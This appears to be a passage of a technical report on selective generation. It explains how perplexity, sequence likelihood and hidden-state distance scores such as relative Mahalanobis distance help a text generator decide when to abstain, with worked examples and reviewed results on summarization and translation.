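# Combining hidden-state distance with perplexity and sequence likelihood to decide when a text generator should abstain

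## Selective generation and how it is measured

Selective generation means showing a language model's output only when a score predicts that the output is good enough, and abstaining otherwise. It applies to systems that write text in response to an input, such as summarizers, translators and question-answering models. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, named it by analogy with selective prediction, an older practice in which a classifier declines cases it would probably get wrong.

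Their paper gives a clear example of an output that should be withheld. They trained a summarizer on BBC news articles and then tested it on CNN and Daily Mail articles. For a story about a man in Kansas City who ran from the police, stripped to his underwear and jumped into a creek, the model's entire summary was "All images are copyrighted". It produced the same summary for an article about a potato crisp shaped like a skull. Human raters gave both summaries 0.2, the lowest possible score. But for another article in the same collection, the model wrote a usable sentence about a football manager's transfer plans, which raters scored 0.8. Refusing every article from the new publishers would have discarded that sentence along with the bad summaries.

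### What the model computes as it writes

A generator of this kind writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At every step it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, given the input x and the tokens already written, and a decoding procedure picks one. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole output y:

p(y|x) = p(y₁|x) × p(y₂|y₁, x) × p(y₃|y₁, y₂, x) × …

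The probability of an output is the product of its token probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 make an output with probability 0.36. An uncertainty score is a number assigned to an output, and a higher score means more reason to abstain. A likelihood score is an uncertainty score computed from the token probabilities. The two likelihood scores that recur throughout this report are maximum sequence probability (MSP), which is one minus the output's probability, and perplexity, which averages over tokens to correct for length.

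Errors are worse in a text generator than in a classifier because the generator writes one token at a time and, as Ren and colleagues point out, an early mistake becomes part of the context for every later token. A generator can also fail in many more ways, since it can write any string rather than pick from a fixed list of labels.

The BBC summarizer has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder computes a vector for every input token at each of its layers, and the decoder does the same for every output token as it writes. These vectors are the model's hidden states, and the next-token probabilities come from the decoder's last layer. (GPT-style models have only a decoder, which handles the prompt and the answer in one stream.) Hidden states provide evidence beyond the probabilities. A distance score measures how far they lie from the hidden states of reference text, for example by Mahalanobis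 distance, which accounts for how the reference points are spread. The model has already computed both the probabilities and the hidden states by the time it finishes an output, so a score based on either takes little extra computation.

Text counts as in-domain if it comes from the same source as the data used to train or fit the system, and as out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. Some OOD text is closer to the training data than other OOD text. Ren and colleagues measured how much vocabulary and phrasing each test collection shared with the BBC training articles. On their overlap index, unseen BBC articles scored 7.3, CNN and Daily Mail stories 6.2, a set of Reddit anecdotes 2.8, and a set of chat dialogues 1.2. They call the other news collections near-OOD and the anecdotes and dialogues far-OOD.

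### A threshold, and three questions about it

The system computes an uncertainty score for each output, shows the output if the score is below a threshold, and abstains otherwise. Abstaining may mean hiding the text, switching the feature off for that input, or passing the case to a person. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, have the last use in mind for fields such as healthcare. Where to set the threshold depends on how harmful a bad output is compared with a missing one, which can't be determined from the score. Researchers therefore mostly compare scores over a range of thresholds, which measures how well each score ranks the outputs from safe to suspect.

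A score used to decide when to abstain can be tested on three separate questions: whether the input is unfamiliar, whether the output is bad, and whether the system's stated confidence can be trusted. A score can do well on one and fail on another.

Unfamiliar input does not always produce bad output. Ren and colleagues also trained an English–French translator, which scored highest on an automatic quality measure when translating legal text from an outside source (0.781, against 0.674 for held-out sentences from the training collection). The legal text was arguably not very unfamiliar, since it shared more of its vocabulary with the training data than any other test set did, and none of their scores for detecting unfamiliar input flagged it. A test set of 2014 news provides stronger evidence, because a distance score separated it fairly well from the held-out sentences and its translations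 were still better, at 0.731. Familiar input can also produce poor output, as summaries of unseen BBC articles averaged only 0.698 with human raters.

Working with supervised models, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither high uncertainty nor a large distance between internal features is the same thing as being OOD. They also argue that this mismatch causes errors that larger models, more data and hybrids of the two signals do not remove. Their objection is to using these scores as OOD detectors, and it leaves open whether the scores can predict quality, which is what selective generation needs.

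A confidence of 0.8 is calibrated if the outputs that receive it have an average quality of 0.8. Raw perplexity and distance can't be interpreted this way, though they may still rank outputs well. Vashurin and colleagues converted raw scores into calibrated confidences by fitting a curve that can only fall as uncertainty rises. Because such a curve never reverses the order of two outputs, nearly every score's usefulness for abstention stayed within 0.001 of its original value on the measure they used. When they instead sorted outputs into bins and reported each bin's average quality, the order could change, and the results for some scores moved by several tenths. A system needs calibration if it shows users a percentage, but not if it only decides which outputs to withhold.

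### From AUROC to the prediction rejection ratio

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the usual measure of how well a score detects unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), input. It is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD example scores higher than a randomly chosen in-domain one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The distance score had an AUROC of 0.798 at separating the 2014 news from held-out sentences, and perplexity had an AUROC of 0.851 at separating chat dialogues from BBC articles.

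AUROC can measure how well a score detects out-of-distribution (OOD) input or how well it detects wrong answers, and the two results are not comparable even for the same score. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) uses AUROC to test whether wrong answers receive higher uncertainty than right ones, and finds that the link is often weak across 46 scores.

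Kendall's rank correlation, written τ, directly measures how well an uncertainty score ranks outputs by quality. A pair of outputs is in the right order if the one with lower uncertainty is also the better one. Ignoring ties, τ is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs, so it ranges from −1 to 1. Values in this field are modest. For summaries of BBC articles, Ren and colleagues found a τ of 0.256 between low perplexity and human ratings.

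Neither statistic tells an operator how much better the displayed outputs become. The quality-versus-abstention curve does. For each abstention rate, withhold that share of outputs, most uncertain first, and plot the average quality of the rest. A good score makes the curve climb early. The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) then condenses the curve into one number:

PRR = (AUC_unc − AUC_rnd) / (AUC_oracle − AUC_rnd)

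AUC_unc is the area under the curve when outputs are withheld according to the score being tested, AUC_rnd is the area when they are withheld at random, and AUC_oracle is the area when they are withheld in a perfect order, worst first. *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (Kumar, Ozaki and colleagues, 2026) sets out the calculation step by step for systems that turn sentences into graphs of their meaning, and the same steps work on a toy case.

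Suppose a model has written five outputs with qualities 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. Score 1 withholds them in the order 0.4, 0.2, 0.9, 0.7 and keeps the 0.8. Score 2 withholds them in the order 0.8, 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and keeps the 0.2. A score would make this kind of error if it ranked a stock phrase like the copyright notice as the model's safest output. The table gives the average quality of the remaining outputs.

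| Outputs withheld | Perfect order | Random order (expected) | Score 1 | Score 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Area (column average) | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.50 |

With five outputs, the curve has steps of equal width, so the area under it is the average of the column. Score 1 has a PRR of (0.72 − 0.60) / (0.77 − 0.60) = 0.12 / 0.17, or about 0.71, which means it achieves 71 percent of the gain that a perfect order would bring. Score 2 has a PRR of −0.10 / 0.17, or about −0.59, so an operator would do better to withhold outputs at random.

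Kendall's τ makes Score 2's failure in the toy case look mild. Score 2 puts four of the ten pairs in the right order and six in the wrong one, which gives a τ of −0.2. This statistic counts every pair equally, whereas PRR reflects that the last output kept is the worst of the five. Vashurin and colleagues similarly object that a rank correlation reveals little about the gain in performance. They also object to AUROC for error detection, because it needs a cut-off between good and bad outputs and the literature has set that cut-off rather arbitrarily. In the toy case, changing only the cut-off changes Score 1's AUROC, which is 1 if every output below 0.5 counts as bad but 0.83 if the cut-off is 0.75.

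*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) notes that many measures of selective generation improve whenever the model itself improves, so a better curve may reflect better outputs rather than a better score for deciding when to abstain. PRR also isolates how well the score orders the outputs, because it compares that ordering with both a random and a perfect ordering of the same outputs.

Papers calculate PRR under different conventions, and values from papers whose conventions differ should not be ranked together. Withholding nearly everything can inflate the average quality of what is left, so *ReDAct* (2026), a paper on agents that defer when uncertain, stops the calculation at 50 percent abstention. The LM-Polygraph tables use the same limit, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) reports results at both 30 and 50 percent. In the toy case, a 50 percent limit raises Score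 1 only from 0.71 to 0.75 but raises Score 2 from −0.59 to −0.25, because most of the harm came at high abstention rates. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) assumes that someone answers the withheld cases correctly, so its random baseline slopes instead of staying flat.

### Who decides what a good output is

The measures above all require quality scores for the outputs, and in practice these scores mostly come from other programs. ROUGE counts the words or word sequences that an output shares with a reference text. BLEURT is a neural network that rates a translation against a reference, roughly from 0 to 1. COMET is a neural network trained on human judgments of translations. Some versions need no reference, so Ren and colleagues could test it as a competing uncertainty score. Vashurin and colleagues instead use COMET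 to measure output quality. AlignScore is a trained model that estimates whether one text supports another.

ROUGE and human ratings can disagree badly on out-of-distribution (OOD) input. When a summarizer trained on BBC articles was given CNN and Daily Mail stories, its ROUGE score fell from 0.474 to 0.226, but its human ratings fell only from 0.698 to 0.624. Much of the drop in ROUGE probably reflects style, since the BBC reference summaries are single sentences and the others run to several. A distance score that only recognized the publisher would therefore predict ROUGE scores well but human ratings much less well. For this reason, Ren and colleagues relied mainly on human ratings for summaries, with three raters for each of 100 summaries from each of four collections.

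Word overlap can also be high when an answer means the opposite of the reference, for example when the two differ only by a "not". Vashurin and colleagues therefore added AlignScore to their benchmark, and this changed which uncertainty score ranked first. On summaries by one 12-billion-parameter model, a score that compares token probabilities with and without the source article had a PRR of 0.61 under ROUGE but 0.04 under AlignScore. Semantic entropy, which samples several outputs and measures how widely their meanings vary, rose from 0.17 to 0.30 and tied for first place. The AlignScore result also needs caution, because the model's summaries averaged only 0.03 on that measure, and few of them can have been good enough to be worth ranking.

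Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, traced part of the problem to answer length. They tested eight uncertainty scores on question answering and varied only the method used to judge the answers. They prove that if the judging method's errors are unrelated to the uncertainty score, AUROC becomes noisier but isn't biased toward any score. If the two share a bias, the ranking of scores is skewed. Sequence probability shrinks with every added token, so long answers look uncertain, and ROUGE in its usual form also gives long answers lower scores. The two then agree for a reason unrelated to correctness. Counting tokens was a competitive uncertainty score under word-overlap measures but came last when language models judged the answers. AlignScore and prompted language models agreed best with human annotators on 450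 sampled answers. The proof covers only AUROC, but PRR uses the same quality values and doesn't correct for a shared bias either. When MSP beats perplexity under ROUGE, part of its lead may come from a preference for short answers.

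## What perplexity and sequence likelihood reveal, and where they mislead

MSP and perplexity start from the same token probabilities and differ only in how they treat length. For an output of T tokens, taking logarithms turns the product of token probabilities into a sum:

log p(y|x) = log p(y₁|x) + log p(y₂|y₁, x) + … + log p(y_T|y₁, …, y_{T−1}, x)

Three quantities follow from it:

MSP = 1 − p(y|x)

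length-normalized log-probability = (1/T) × log p(y|x)

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × log p(y|x))

Perplexity is 1 when every token has probability 1, and it rises as tokens become less probable. Its reciprocal is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a perplexity of 1.25 corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.8. Length-normalized log-probability ranks outputs the same way as perplexity, with the sign reversed. Many papers replace MSP with the negative log-likelihood, −log p(y|x), which also keeps the ranking. The choice for abstention is therefore between the output's total log-probability and its average per token.

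### The effect of length

Suppose a model gives every token a probability of 0.9. An output of 5 tokens then has a probability of 0.59, and an output of 30 tokens has a probability of 0.04. Their MSP scores are 0.41 and 0.96, so a system with a threshold of 0.5 would show the short output and withhold the long one only because of its length. Perplexity, which adjusts for length, is 1.11 for both.

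Averaging over tokens tends to overcorrect for length. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, ran the open model Llama 3.1 8B on translation, news summarization and school mathematics, and fitted a straight line to each uncertainty score against output length. The score based on the probability of the whole sequence (MSP) rose with length, while perplexity, which averages over tokens, fell. Translation quality hardly changed with length, so both trends were mostly spurious for translations.

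A likely reason for the fall is that later tokens are easier to predict. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) sorts tokens by position in a response and finds that average log-probability rises steadily from beginning to end. If a model gives the first five tokens a probability of 0.8 and every later token 0.95, a 30-token output looks safer than a 10-token one (a perplexity of 1.08 versus 1.15) only because a larger share of its tokens are easy to predict.

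Length can also be evidence of error. In the mathematics problems that Vashurin and colleagues tested, longer solutions were less often correct, while longer news summaries scored slightly better. Their correction subtracts the fitted length trend from the uncertainty score. For these two tasks, it then adds back the part that matches a trend in quality, which requires some outputs of known quality. *UMAS* (2026), a paper on systems of cooperating language models, reports that response length alone predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.66 across 20 settings, and 0.56 among responses of similar length. Switching that paper's own score to per-token probabilities made the score worse.

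Comparisons on question answering mostly favour the total over the average. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Probabilities Are All You Need*, tested five open models on three question-answering datasets. On two of them, TriviaQA and SciQ (science questions), the unnormalized score had the higher AUROC in eight of ten cases. The largest gap of the ten was 0.797 against 0.573, for Falcon-11B on SciQ. But they counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE score passed 0.3, and Santilli and colleagues showed that ROUGE, like MSP, is biased toward short answers.

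Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues provide a better check in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025), because they averaged over several language-model judges and added tasks with exact answers, such as code that must pass its tests. They still found length normalization harmful in nearly every setting. The exception was detecting input with shuffled words. Perplexity's ranking also depended on the judging method. It was among the top three scores on 12.5 percent of question-answering datasets under the averaged judges, and on 44 percent when they picked the judging method that favoured it most.

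### One wrong token in a fluent text

Suppose a 30-token sentence contains a wrong date. The model gave the date a probability of 0.01 and each of the other 29 tokens 0.95, so the perplexity is about 1.225. A second 30-token sentence, with every token at 0.8, has a perplexity of 1.25, so the sentence with the wrong date looks safer. It also looks safer under MSP, because perplexity and MSP always rank outputs of equal length in the same order.

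The date is easy to miss because most tokens in a text carry little information about whether the text is right. *Back to Basics* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, estimates that roughly 20 percent of positions substantially affect the subsequent reasoning. At the rest, the top candidate often has a probability above 0.9. Averaging over the whole output dilutes the effect of the few uncertain positions.

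Scoring an output by its least probable token would flag the wrong date, but it would also flag any correct word that is just as improbable. *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence* (2025) points out that a single unusual word can lower the length-normalized score of a response that is otherwise highly probable. A rare but correct surname with probability 0.01 would give our sentence the same perplexity as the wrong date. In tests by Ielanskyi and colleagues, the least-probable-token score reached the top three no more often than perplexity did under the averaged judges.

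*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that a version of this failure is unavoidable for a broad class of decoder-only models. In the paper's setting, the model must copy a string of zeros and ones. Suppose it correctly copies every prefix of some infinite string, giving each correct bit a probability of at least 1 − γ. Then, for any ε > 0, at every sufficiently large length there is another string that the model copies wrongly and whose log-perplexity is below −log(1 − γ) + ε. As the model approaches certainty on the first string, γ goes to zero and the bound goes to ε, which can be arbitrarily small.

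The proof relies on continuity. Changing one bit in a very long input barely changes the model's output probabilities, so the model tends to write the same string it would have written without the change. The authors illustrated this with a string of 0s and a string of 0s ending in a 1. In both a small purpose-built model and Gemma 3 4B, the probability of copying the final 1 fell sharply as the strings grew, while the perplexities of the two strings moved closer together. The results for Gemma were noisy, partly because it sometimes tried to stop early.

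Their theorem concerns the perplexity of the correct string, whereas selective generation uses the perplexity of the model's own output. The result also applies to that output if the model always picks the more probable bit, because the output is then at least as probable at every step as the correct string. The theorem shows that confident errors exist but does not estimate how common they are in ordinary text.

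### Why likelihood predicts quality, and what else it counts

Despite these faults, likelihood is a sensible signal for detecting errors, because training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the log-probability of the reference tokens given the input. Ren and colleagues say this is why perplexity predicts quality on in-domain data.

The argument has a gap because training scores the reference text, whereas a likelihood score applies to the model's own text. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer a way to close it in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. If a model puts 70 percent of its probability on its most likely answer for a group of questions but is right on only 60 percent of them, shifting some probability away from those answers would reduce the training loss. A well-trained model should therefore already reflect that shift. They prove that a model is perfectly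 calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. They assume that training finds such adjustments, and they support this assumption with partial theoretical results and many experiments.

This reasoning applies only to data like the training data. The loss is an average over those data, so it does not directly penalize the model for misplacing probability on kinds of text that training left out.

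The probability of an answer's meaning can be much higher than the probability of its exact words. Asked for the capital of France, a model might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence. Suppose it gives these three wordings probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The model has put 0.9 on the right answer, but if it writes "It's Paris", the MSP uncertainty score is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, describe this as a choice of objective. The same set of possible outputs can look uncertain if only identical strings count as agreement, and certain if different spellings or phrasings of one answer count together. MSP and perplexity use the exact string. Free-form tasks such as summarization allow many good wordings, so this should add more noise to the scores there than in one-word answers.

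### The 2022 tests on summaries and translations

Ren and colleagues measured how perplexity changes as the input becomes less familiar. They fine-tuned PEGASUS, a pre-trained encoder–decoder model, on XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. They then tested it on unseen XSum articles and five other datasets. The near-OOD datasets were CNN/DailyMail and Newsroom (articles from 38 news publishers). The far-OOD datasets were Reddit TIFU (personal anecdotes), ForumSum (forum conversations) and SAMSum (chat dialogues).

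Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated 100 summaries from each of XSum, CNN/DailyMail, Reddit TIFU and SAMSum on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers asked them to consider whether each summary was informative, faithful to the article and fluent, then took the median of each summary's three ratings and divided it by 5.

The researchers trained a Transformer translation model from scratch on the WMT15 English–French collection. They tested it on held-out WMT15 sentences, three sets of news and news-discussion text, five specialist sets (law, medicine, the Koran, information technology and film subtitles) and MTNT, a set of noisy Reddit comments, and measured quality with BLEURT. To fit the distance scores, they used 10,000 examples each from XSum and the web collection C4 for summarization, and 100,000 each from WMT15 and the web collection ParaCrawl for translation.

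The table shows their results on how well the summarizer's perplexity separates each collection from XSum (AUROC) and how strongly low perplexity correlates with human ratings within each collection (Kendall's τ).

| Collection | AUROC against XSum | τ with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| XSum (in-domain) | – | 0.256 |
| CNN/DailyMail (near) | 0.424 | 0.186 |
| Newsroom (near) | 0.665 | not rated |
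| Reddit TIFU (far) | 0.909 | 0.081 |
| ForumSum (far) | 0.800 | not rated |
| SAMSum (far) | 0.851 | 0.068 |

An AUROC of 0.424 is worse than chance. The model was typically more confident in its summaries of CNN and Daily Mail stories than in its summaries of in-domain BBC articles (XSum), although raters liked the CNN and Daily Mail summaries less. Perplexity did separate the anecdotes and dialogues from XSum, but within those collections it barely distinguished good summaries from bad. With 100 summaries and no real relationship, Kendall's τ has a standard error of about 0.07, so neither 0.081 nor 0.068 is distinguishable from zero.

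Pooling all four rated collections raises τ to 0.300, higher than in any one of them, because the anecdotes and dialogues had higher perplexity and worse summaries overall. An operator who saw only the pooled figure could conclude that perplexity works well on mixed input, when much of the correlation came from differences between the collections.

For translations, perplexity failed to recognize most of the unfamiliar collections, with an AUROC below 0.5 on six of the nine. Perplexity was lower on subtitles than on held-out sentences, even though the subtitle translations were clearly worse (average BLEURT of 0.552 against 0.674). It was more useful for ranking translations by quality within a collection. Its τ was 0.309 on the held-out sentences, about 0.22 on the medical, Koran, technology and subtitle sets, and 0.341 on the noisy Reddit comments. Likelihood therefore remained fairly useful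 for ranking unfamiliar translations, but lost nearly all its value for far-OOD summaries. These weaknesses led Ren and colleagues to combine perplexity with distance.

### Likelihood in current language models

The 2022 models were small encoder–decoders, each trained for one task. Current large language models are trained on far more varied text, so fewer inputs should be unfamiliar to them, but they also undergo post-training after learning to predict text. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that post-training significantly degrades the calibration of token probabilities.

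In more than 650 experiments, Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models that answered directly were almost always well calibrated when sampled answers were grouped by meaning, but many post-trained models were overconfident. Their theory may explain the difference, because its calibration guarantee depends on the text-prediction loss, and methods that reward preferred answers use a different objective. A comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B also suggests that the type of training matters. The base version and one fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than a third version, which had also learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

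Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, tested up to 20 models on science and mathematics questions. When asked to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter, many instruction-tuned models, though not Mistral's, put nearly all their probability on one option, whether or not it was right. Results for models that reason at length before answering varied by developer. Token probabilities were just as concentrated in gpt-oss and Magistral, but remained spread across the options in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. The researchers suspect that differences in training explain this, but they had no access to the training details.

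Sequence likelihood also shrinks as answers get longer. Mean response length in their second experiment ranged from 286 to 2,403 tokens, depending on the dataset. Even if every token has a probability of 0.99, a 286-token output has a probability of about 0.06, and a 2,403-token output about 3 in 100 billion. Müller and colleagues found that a score built by multiplying token confidences fell to nearly zero on long answers, whether they were right or wrong. A system can still rank such small numbers by their logarithms, but length then strongly affects the ranking.

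However, abstention depends on ranking, not calibration. Ielanskyi and colleagues tested ranking and found that all their uncertainty scores did poorly on models without post-training, even though these models are better calibrated. On instruction-tuned models, perplexity was above average among the scores but not the best for any task, so likelihood still carries information about errors in post-trained models. None of these newer studies repeats the 2022 test of how perplexity's link with quality changes in each collection as the input becomes less familiar.

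Some confident errors also occur on questions that the model can answer. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) selected trivia questions that a model consistently got right when asked directly, then changed the prompt without changing the question's meaning. Three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, both with and without instruction tuning, sometimes switched to a wrong answer and gave it high probability. A likelihood threshold that accepts the model's confident correct answers would also accept these errors. Distance from familiar text may not catch them either, because the questions are ordinary trivia.

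## Measuring how far a hidden state lies from familiar text

A generator computes a hidden state for every token, and texts differ in length, so a distance score first has to reduce each text to one vector. Ren and colleagues average the vectors from the last layer. For an input of L tokens with encoder states h₁ to h_L, and an output of T tokens with decoder states g₁ to g_T:

input embedding z = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_L) / L

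output embedding w = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T) / T

An embedding is a vector that represents a text. In the English–French translator, each embedding has 512 coordinates. The input embedding represents the text the model received, and the output embedding represents the text it wrote.

### The Mahalanobis distance

The next step is to fit a Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions, to the embeddings of reference text from the training domain. Its mean μ is the average embedding. Its covariance matrix Σ records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The Mahalanobis distance (MD) of a new embedding is

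MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

If the coordinates are uncorrelated, the formula squares the deviation in each coordinate, divides the square by that coordinate's variance and sums the results. A deviation therefore counts more in directions where the reference texts vary little. Up to a constant, half the MD equals the negative logarithm of the Gaussian's density at that point, which is why many papers call such scores density-based.

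Ren and colleagues fit one Gaussian to the embeddings of training inputs and another to the embeddings of the reference outputs, such as the summaries that came with the BBC articles. A raw Mahalanobis distance (MD) means little by itself because its scale depends on the number of dimensions. The average MD of the embeddings used for fitting equals that number, so an ordinary sentence has an MD of around 512 in the translator.

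### Subtracting the distance to broad web text

MD adds up deviations in hundreds of directions, and many of these may have nothing to do with whether a text belongs to the training domain. To correct for this, Ren and colleagues fit a second Gaussian to a broad background collection of web text, C4 for summarization and ParaCrawl for translation. The relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) subtracts the MD to this background, written MD₀:

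RMD(z) = MD(z) − MD₀(z)

A negative RMD suggests that a text is closer to the training domain than to general web text, and a positive RMD suggests the opposite.

A two-dimensional example shows how much the subtraction can change a score. The in-domain Gaussian has mean (0, 0) and variances 4 and 1, and the background Gaussian has mean (0, 3) and variances 4 and 4. Neither has any correlation between its two dimensions. The point (6, 0) has an MD of 6²/4 + 0²/1 = 9, and the point (0, 3) has an MD of 0²/4 + 3²/1 = 9.

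| Point | Straight-line distance from (0, 0) | MD | MD₀ | RMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 0) | 6 | 9 | 11.25 | −2.25 |
| (0, 3) | 3 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 2.25 | −2.25 |

MD rates the points (6, 0) and (0, 3) as equally unfamiliar. RMD gives them different scores because (0, 3) lies exactly where web text is most common, while (6, 0) is even farther from web text than from the training domain.

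The point (6, 0) in the bottom row of the table has the same RMD as the in-domain mean, −2.25. Both Gaussians have the same mean and variance in the horizontal direction, so horizontal deviations cancel, and even (60, 0) would have the same RMD. This cancellation removes variation that all text shares, but it could also hide an input that is far from both Gaussians. Ren and colleagues tested RMD only on naturally occurring text, where this is less of a risk than with corrupted input.

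For output embeddings, the background Gaussian is fitted to text that the model decoded, such as its own summaries of C4 pages. One reason is that web pages do not come with reference summaries. The other is that a model tends to write worse text when its input is unfamiliar, and including this flawed text in the background increases the contrast with the good reference outputs. Output RMD may therefore respond to signs of a bad output as well as to an unusual subject.

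### A classifier, a robust Gaussian and nearest neighbors

Given an in-domain collection and a background collection, one can also train a binary classifier to tell them apart. Ren and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the embeddings and used its raw output for the background class, before conversion to a probability, as the distance score. Training the classifier requires no examples of the unfamiliar text it will later score.

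RMD and the classifier are related. If both classes are Gaussian and equally common, the log-odds that an embedding comes from the background equal half the RMD plus a constant. If the two Gaussians also share a covariance matrix, the squared terms cancel and the log-odds become a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant, the form used in logistic regression. The covariances in RMD can differ, so its boundary between familiar and unfamiliar text can be curved.

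Robust density estimation keeps a single Gaussian but fits it differently. A covariance matrix for 512 coordinates has about 131,000 separate entries, and a few odd texts in the reference set can distort them. To limit this distortion, the method in *Efficient Out-of-Domain Detection for Sequence to Sequence Models* (Vazhentsev, Tsvigun and colleagues, 2023) first uses principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce the embeddings to the directions in which they vary most. It then applies the Minimum Covariance Determinant method, which estimates the covariance from the most compact subset of the reference points, so that outliers have little influence. The score is the MD in the reduced space. The open-source toolkit LM-Polygraph uses a nonlinear version of PCA and keeps 100 components (*Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.rde*).

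Nearest-neighbor distance does not fit a Gaussian or assume any other shape for the reference data. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes the usual method, which scales every embedding to length 1 and then measures the straight-line distance from the new embedding to its k-th nearest neighbor in the reference set. Computing the same distance for each reference embedding gives a threshold, such as the value that only 5 percent of them exceed. The method does require the user to choose k and store all the reference embeddings.

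### Detecting unfamiliar articles and sentences

Ren and colleagues compared MD, RMD and the classifier on the summarizer and translator they had used in their perplexity tests. The table gives the AUROC for separating each collection from unseen BBC articles.

| Collection | Input MD | Input RMD | Input classifier | Output MD | Output RMD | Output classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail (near) | 0.651 | 0.828 | 0.997 | 0.944 | 0.958 | 0.989 |
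| Newsroom (near) | 0.799 | 0.930 | 0.959 | 0.933 | 0.962 | 0.982 |
| Reddit TIFU (far) | 0.974 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| ForumSum (far) | 0.977 | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.973 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| SAMSum (far) | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.985 | 0.998 | 0.997 |

Every distance score had a higher AUROC than perplexity on every collection. All the distance scores did well on anecdotes and dialogues, so the methods differ mainly on news from other publishers.

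The classifier was best at recognizing CNN and Daily Mail stories, but this may not help in deciding when to abstain. Raters liked summaries of these stories nearly as much as summaries of BBC articles, and a score that separates the two sources almost perfectly barely reflects that the CNN and Daily Mail summaries are better than summaries of chat dialogues. The classifier's scores for other publishers' news largely overlapped with those for anecdotes and dialogues, whereas RMD placed that news between the BBC articles and the far-OOD collections. For this reason, Ren and colleagues suggest that RMD may suit selective generation better.

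They also used the scores to find the unfamiliar part of an article by removing one sentence at a time and recomputing the distance. In a news article with embedded tweets, removing them brought the article closer to the training domain.

The corresponding results for translation show the AUROC against held-out sentences from the training collection.

| Collection | Input MD | Input RMD | Input classifier | Output MD | Output RMD | Output classifier |
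|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, 2014 | 0.534 | 0.798 | 0.864 | 0.609 | 0.786 | 0.822 |
| News discussion, 2015 (development set) | 0.671 | 0.866 | 0.904 | 0.733 | 0.858 | 0.860 |
| News discussion, 2015 (test set) | 0.670 | 0.863 | 0.904 | 0.739 | 0.861 | 0.865 |
| Law | 0.511 | 0.389 | 0.485 | 0.482 | 0.355 | 0.507 |
| Medicine | 0.704 | 0.840 | 0.813 | 0.784 | 0.845 | 0.783 |
| Koran | 0.737 | 0.957 | 0.963 | 0.838 | 0.939 | 0.942 |
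| Information technology | 0.828 | 0.959 | 0.928 | 0.900 | 0.951 | 0.890 |
| Film subtitles | 0.900 | 0.969 | 0.950 | 0.935 | 0.959 | 0.910 |
| Reddit comments | 0.668 | 0.943 | 0.963 | 0.794 | 0.922 | 0.931 |

Subtracting the background helped on every collection except law. The choice of background mattered less, since most AUROCs changed by only a few hundredths when Ren and colleagues replaced ParaCrawl with individual sentences from C4.

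Output embeddings worked better for summaries of news from other publishers, but input RMD slightly outperformed output RMD on most translation sets. Ren and colleagues suspect that the output embedding is more informative for summaries because bad summaries are often repetitive or miss the subject, which makes them very different from reference summaries.

Input RMD's clear failure was on legal text. Its AUROC of 0.389 means that a legal sentence usually looked more familiar than a held-out sentence from the training collection. Using C4 as the background lowered the AUROC to 0.269. Plain MD gave an AUROC close to 0.5, as the legal text's large vocabulary overlap with the training data would suggest, so subtracting the background distance caused the reversal. Legal sentences are probably about as close to the training text as held-out sentences are, but farther from general web text. This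 failure is harmless for an operator who wants good translations, since the legal translations were the best of all.

### Tests on BART and T5

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested plain MD and robust density estimation on other pre-trained encoder–decoders: mBART for translation, BART for summarization and T5 for question answering. Their unfamiliar inputs included text from other domains, text in the wrong language and in-domain text with its words shuffled. They did not test RMD.

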